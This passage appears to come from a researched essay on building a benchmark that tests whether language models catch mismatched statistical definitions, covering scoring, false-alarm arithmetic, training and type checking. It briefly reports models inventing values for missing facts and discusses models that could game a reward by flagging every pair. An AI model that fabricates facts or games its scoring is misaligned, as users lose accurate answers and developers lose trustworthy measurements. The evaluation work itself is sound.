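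The location of the definition should also vary. It could be in the same sentence as the figure, in a footnote, or only in a source that the model has to open. If a model catches mismatches when the definition is in the sentence but not when it is only in the source, the model probably understands the definitions but isn't checking the source.

Finally, testers should put each question to the model twice, in separate conversations, once asking only which region has worse youth unemployment and once adding an instruction to check the definitions. The difference between the scores would show how often the model can detect a mismatch but doesn't without a hint.

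That difference could be large. *Calling the AI bluff*, a test by Earn Honest Dollar, a marketplace for AI agents, used 42 pairs of web pages that differ by one row. One page contains the requested fact, such as a current price, and the other has only a decoy, such as an old price. In September 2026, 16 models invented a value for 70.7% of the missing facts. When told to leave missing values blank and not to guess, they invented a value for 20.2%. GPT-6 Luna invented values in 25 of 36 cases without that instruction and in 5 with it.

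The marketplace ran each model only once, and its scores cover only the pages where the fact was missing. The scores therefore don't show whether the instruction also made models withhold facts that were on the page. A mismatch test has to score its controls to catch this kind of error.

Each starting pair has 11 versions, made up of the untouched pair, five changed pairs and five reworded controls. Testing each version with the definition in three places and with two prompts makes 66 questions, so 50 starting pairs would give 3,300. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark designers to justify their sample size. With 50 starting pairs, each combination of field, place and prompt would have 50 mismatched items. If a model caught 80% of them, its score would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, which is precise enough to find large weaknesses but not to rank similar models.

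### Scoring the four abilities

A single score would hide the differences between detecting, identifying, correcting and declining. The benchmark could score them as follows:

| Ability | Items | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | All mismatched pairs | Warning that the figures may not be comparable |
| Naming | All mismatched pairs | Identifying the changed field |
| Repairing | Mismatched pairs with the data for a conversion | Giving the right figure, such as 20% for region A |
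| Declining | Mismatched pairs without those data | Not ranking the regions, and explaining what is missing |
| Avoiding false alarms | Both kinds of control | Ranking the regions without a warning |

A benchmark that tests whether models notice mismatched denominators should state the denominators of its own scores. If a model notices 80 of 100 mismatches and correctly names 60 of them, it has named 60% of all mismatches but 75% of those it noticed. The first figure matters more to users, and developers can use the second to see where the model went wrong.

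Tests should also use more than two grades for whether a model notices a mismatch. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how models respond to false statements, distinguishes explicit refutation, indirect pushback and affirmation. A vague remark that "definitions may vary" would count as indirect pushback. If the model also made that remark in its responses to the controls, the remark would reflect habit rather than detection.

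Another model could grade the answers, because it would be told which field had changed. In FIND, GPT-4.1 was given the expected answer, and its grades agreed with those of human graders with a Cohen's kappa of 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement. The three BullshitBench judges agree about 80% of the time. Whoever runs the benchmark should check the grader separately on mismatched pairs and controls, since different errors in the two groups would distort the result.

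### Mismatches from published work

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. Lovering and colleagues also tested models on 45 financial reports with real errors that analysts had found, and the best models caught only 7% to 11% of the errors. Most involved sums over long tables, which alone may have made them harder to find. GPT-5 found the inconsistency in 12 of 25 research papers whose authors later fixed it.

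A mismatch benchmark therefore also needs real-world examples. Fact-checkers have explained many suitable ones, such as the claim about an average tax increase that left out most households. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* announces a public benchmark of AI output, which could supply more examples.

Company accounts are another source of examples. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) describes a company whose administrative expenses were $10.1 million in an official filing and $76.3 million on the web. The larger figure included discontinued operations. A model that compared the web figure with a competitor's filing would make a boundary error.

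Research on AI safety has good examples too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 45.4%, 50.4% and 58.3% for the same 700 responses from a model, depending on how the researchers average the responses and whether they exclude some. The size of the effect they were studying also varied, but it remained clearly above zero under all three rules. A good response to this item would refuse to compare the 45.4% with a rate from another experiment, but would still accept that the effect exists.

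Natural items are harder to label. When two experts graded GPT-5's suggestions in FIND, they at first agreed on only 58.8% and had to discuss the rest. Existing sets of conflicting sources don't solve the problem. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) uses 458 search questions sorted into five categories, none of which is differing definitions. The closest category, "complementary information", covers answers that differ but can all be correct.

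*BioDivergence* (2026), a benchmark of conflicting medical claims, has more useful labels. It separates direct contradictions from conflicts that different study conditions can explain, such as when one study covers children and another adults, or when two studies use different laboratory methods. A similar set of labels for statistics could use the five fields in the table of changes. The test items should also be recent, because a model may have seen an old fact-check during training.

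### How false alarms add up

Suppose a model catches 80% of mismatched pairs, which is its *hit rate*, and wrongly flags 30% of sound pairs. A standard measure of how well it tells the two apart is *d′* ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Here d′ is 0.842 − (−0.524), or about 1.37. A model that flagged pairs at random would have a d′ of 0, even if it flagged nearly all of them.

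A reader needs to know something else, which is how often a warning is right. That depends on how common mismatches are. If 10% of 1,000 comparisons are mismatched, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| Total | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 350 warnings (23%) are right. If half the comparisons were mismatched, 400 of 550 warnings (73%) would be right. A test with equal numbers of mismatched and sound pairs can therefore make a model's warnings look far more reliable than they would be in use.

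The model could warn less readily. With the same d′, and assuming that the normal curves behind it fit, its options include:

| Mismatches caught, out of 100 | Sound pairs flagged, out of 900 | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 270 | 23% |
| 53 | 90 | 37% |
| 39 | 45 | 46% |
| 17 | 9 | 65% |

The best row depends on how much harm a missed mismatch does compared with a false alarm. In the first row, the model raises about 3.4 false alarms for each mismatch it catches, so its warnings are worthwhile only if a missed mismatch does more than 3.4 times as much harm as a false alarm. This is likely for a central bank's report, but perhaps not for a casual question to a chatbot.

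Real models can be much worse than this example. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, gave models 4,618 definitions from an international standard and an altered version of each. Some alterations swapped words, and others removed a qualifying phrase. The models had to say whether each definition was correct. The last column here follows from the published rates:

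| Model | Altered definitions rejected | Correct definitions rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 96.2% | 83.7% | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 96.1% | 66.8% | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning | 63.0% | 25.4% | 1.0 |

GPT-5.2 without reasoning would have ranked first and Opus last on a test with only altered definitions. With correct definitions included, Opus was slightly better at telling them from altered ones. Reasoning didn't help GPT-5.2 catch more altered definitions, but it reduced false alarms. In a sample of the wrongly rejected definitions, Ejaz and colleagues found that most models had usually invented a fault. This is a good reason to score separately whether a model names the fault correctly.

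Missing phrases were harder to catch than wrong words. Opus rejected 83% of the definitions with swapped words but only 48% of those with a missing phrase. In one case, GPT-5.2 accepted a definition that lacked the words "in a primary element" and supplied the missing idea in its explanation. A model could similarly assume that the denominator of "8% unemployment" is the labour force.

*The More the Better?* (Liu, 2026) reports a much better result from testing models on 300 artificial credit memos of about 1,100 words each. Each model checked the memos against six written requirements, for example that every calculation must use the income stated earlier in the memo. Some defects came with an explanation that made them look reasonable. In one example, which closely resembles a boundary mismatch, the memo gives a monthly income of NT$37,000 but bases a calculation on NT$31,700, the same income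 without overtime.

| Model | Defects with an explanation caught | All defects caught | Sound items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 56% | 61% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 73% | 79% | 4.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 79% | 83% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 99% | 0.0% |

The newer Claude models can evidently find a shift in definition in a short document when the instructions specify exactly what must match. At Haiku's rates, about 88% of warnings would be right even if only 10% of items were defective. But Liu didn't test whether the models would notice the overtime without requirements specifying what to compare, so the experiment is much closer to the version of the proposed test that includes an instruction to check definitions.

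Liu also divided the six requirements among three agents running on the same model. This raised the share of explained defects caught by 8 to 10 percentage points on the three models that had missed some. But it increased false alarms on all four models, partly because agents flagged correct sentences that fell under requirements they hadn't been given. On the two Claude models, it worked better to use the three calls to run the full check three times and flag anything that any run had flagged. For a second opinion on a comparison, it is probably better to give each reviewer the whole problem.

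### Degrees of comparability

A yes-or-no label is too crude for some pairs. A possible alternative is the four-level scale that Rovai proposed for chemical records in August 2026, adapted from methods that psychologists use to check whether a questionnaire works the same way in different groups. Each level requires one more detail to match or be recorded. The third, for example, requires both records to state the reference series behind a calculated index, and only 120 of the 167,331 pairs of records reached it.

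The same approach could work for statistics, but the levels would have to follow from what the figures support, and not from the number of matching fields. Two figures with the same unit, ages and period can still be useless together if their denominators differ. Possible levels for regions A and B are:

| Level | Example | What a model can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject | A's ratio is 8%, B's rate is 15% | Nothing about which region is worse |
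| Same order under both definitions | A's ratio is 8%, B's rate is 5% | A is worse, but not by how much |
| Comparable after conversion | A's ratio is 8%, B's rate is 15%, and A's labour force is 40% of its young people | A's rate is higher, at 20% against 15% |
| Comparable as published | A's rate is 20%, B's rate is 15% | A's rate is 5 points higher |

The second level follows because a region's ratio can't be higher than its rate. A's rate must be at least 8%, above B's 5%, and B's ratio can be at most 5%, below A's 8%. A is therefore worse by either definition, even though the published figures use different ones. A benchmark that rewarded models for declining all mismatched comparisons would mark the best answer wrong.

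So far, Rovai has applied the four levels only to chemistry. For statistics, experts would have to decide which conclusions each pair supports, and they would disagree about some. Invented data would make this easier, because the designer would know both the rate and the ratio for each region.

### Training on edited pairs

The simplest way to train a model to detect mismatches is *fine-tuning*, in which it learns from example questions with good responses. Edited pairs could supply thousands of examples. The closest evidence comes from Aarnes and Setty's work on altered claims. Their training made a small model far more accurate, except on a kind of alteration missing from its training examples.

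If training fails, it will probably be because the model learned patterns in the automatic edits instead of what makes figures comparable. In Ejaz and colleagues' results, models caught swapped words more easily than missing phrases, perhaps because an automatic swap leaves a word that sounds slightly wrong in context. A model trained on such edits could learn to spot awkward wording, which real metadata doesn't have.

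Editors could avoid this by copying definitions word for word from statistical offices. They could also hold back one field, for example by training on denominators, boundaries, units and periods and testing on counting rules. If the model did well on the new field and on natural items, it would probably have learned something general. Including reworded controls in the training set would penalize the model for objecting to every difference in wording.

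### Rewarding correct answers

In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Edited pairs suit this method because a program can check whether the final answer is A, B or "can't tell", and whether the converted figure is 20%. Scoring the explanation requires a *rubric*, a list of marking criteria like those in DRACO.

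Some evidence suggests that training can teach models to object to flawed questions. On BullshitBench, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 43% and the later Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91%, while DeepSeek V3.2 scored only 13% despite having 685 billion parameters. Arena concludes that the ability is trainable, which is plausible, but the scores don't show which part of the training made the difference or whether Sonnet 4.6 also objects to more good questions.

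A model trained to detect mismatches could learn to flag every pair of statistics. This would be its best strategy if it gained 1 point for each mismatch it caught and lost none for false alarms. Subtracting 1 point for each false alarm would reduce that strategy's average score to zero if half the pairs were mismatched. Lovering and colleagues intend FIND only for evaluation for a similar reason, since a model trained on it could raise its score by listing more and more suspected errors.

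Mismatches may still be rarer in use than in training. A model trained on equal numbers of mismatched and sound pairs would learn a mismatch rate of 50%. With a d′ of 1.37, it would catch about 75% of mismatches and flag 25% of sound pairs. If only 10% of comparisons in use were mismatched, about one warning in four would be correct.

A developer could correct this by penalizing each false alarm nine times as heavily as before, which has the same effect as training with 10% mismatches. But a weak model would then rarely warn and would catch only about 18% of mismatches. The penalty should depend on how much harm each kind of error does, which may differ between a chatbot and a tool for statisticians.

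### Asking what the user means

Some questions have no right answer until the user chooses a definition. Someone who asks where youth unemployment is worse may want the rate or the ratio, and a model that has both figures for each region could ask which one they mean. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) reports a test of a related skill, using 30 problems that a model should either solve or flag. Seven of the problems left out necessary information. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro handled all seven correctly, Claude Haiku 4.5 handled six, and Gemini 3 Pro handled five. Seven problems are too few to rank the models, and flagging a gap is easier than asking a useful question about it.

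A model rewarded for asking clarifying questions could start to ask them about everything, which is another kind of false alarm. Training could deduct a small amount from the reward for each question and include many cases where asking is pointless, such as pairs with the same definitions or pairs where every reasonable definition gives the same ranking. It should also reward answers that cover both possibilities, such as "A by the rate, B by the ratio", which is short and more helpful than a question.

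### Definitions as types

Another option is to leave the comparison of definitions to ordinary software. In programming, a *type* is a label that determines what a program may do with a value. The language F#, for example, can attach units to numbers and reject a program that adds metres to seconds. Types for statistics would also include the denominator, boundary, counting rule and period:

A: 8 [per cent of young people, ages 15 to 24, March 2026]

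B: 15 [per cent of youth labour force, ages 15 to 24, March 2026]

A checker would not rank these figures because their denominators differ. If it also had A's labour force share of 0.40, it could divide the 8 by that share to get 20 and allow the comparison. Software should do that arithmetic too, since the small models that Sasaki and colleagues tested made the most errors when two quantities were nearly equal.

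The Statistics Netherlands benchmark already has a simple version of this check, but only for units. *OGDA* (2026) comes closer to checking definitions by connecting data-analysis agents to an *ontology*, a formal description of what the data mean. Its list of error types still includes using the wrong population, period or definition. In one example, the ontology had no description of the file the agent needed, so the agent's searches found nothing.

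The checker also has to examine the calculation. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports excluding trial accounts when its query included them. Another agent might report total revenue when the user needs revenue per customer. Both calculations run without errors, and only a check of the query would catch the first mistake.

Type checking fails when the labels are wrong. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) describes an analysis that matched people in two formerly separate organisations partly by job title. The AI reported that the groups were well balanced, but the organisations used the titles differently. A type checker would have missed the difference too, because the labels were identical. Someone has to compare what the labels mean before software uses them to check comparisons.

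Labels can also differ when the meaning is the same. In one of Rovai's chemical databases, 84% of records include a setting called collision energy, but they express it in 1,023 different ways. Exact text matching finds only 9% of the comparisons that become possible once these entries are standardised. A strict type checker would raise a false alarm for most of the rest. If a field is empty, the checker should report it as unknown and never as a match, because two records that both omit the denominator may have used different ones.

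A language model could read the definition from the surrounding text, fill in the type and quote the sentence it used. People could then check a sample against the quotes. Rovai did this with a simpler extraction program and abandoned one part of it after only 4 of 12 sampled values were correct. Another part got all 12 correct, but a sample that small is consistent with a true accuracy of 76%.

Type checks make the most sense for statistical offices, which control their own definitions and can fill in the fields once for everyone. The Eurostat experiment suggests that even a short metadata card can help a lot. A chatbot that compares figures from two newspapers will often find the fields empty, so it needs training to notice what is missing and mention it only when it matters.
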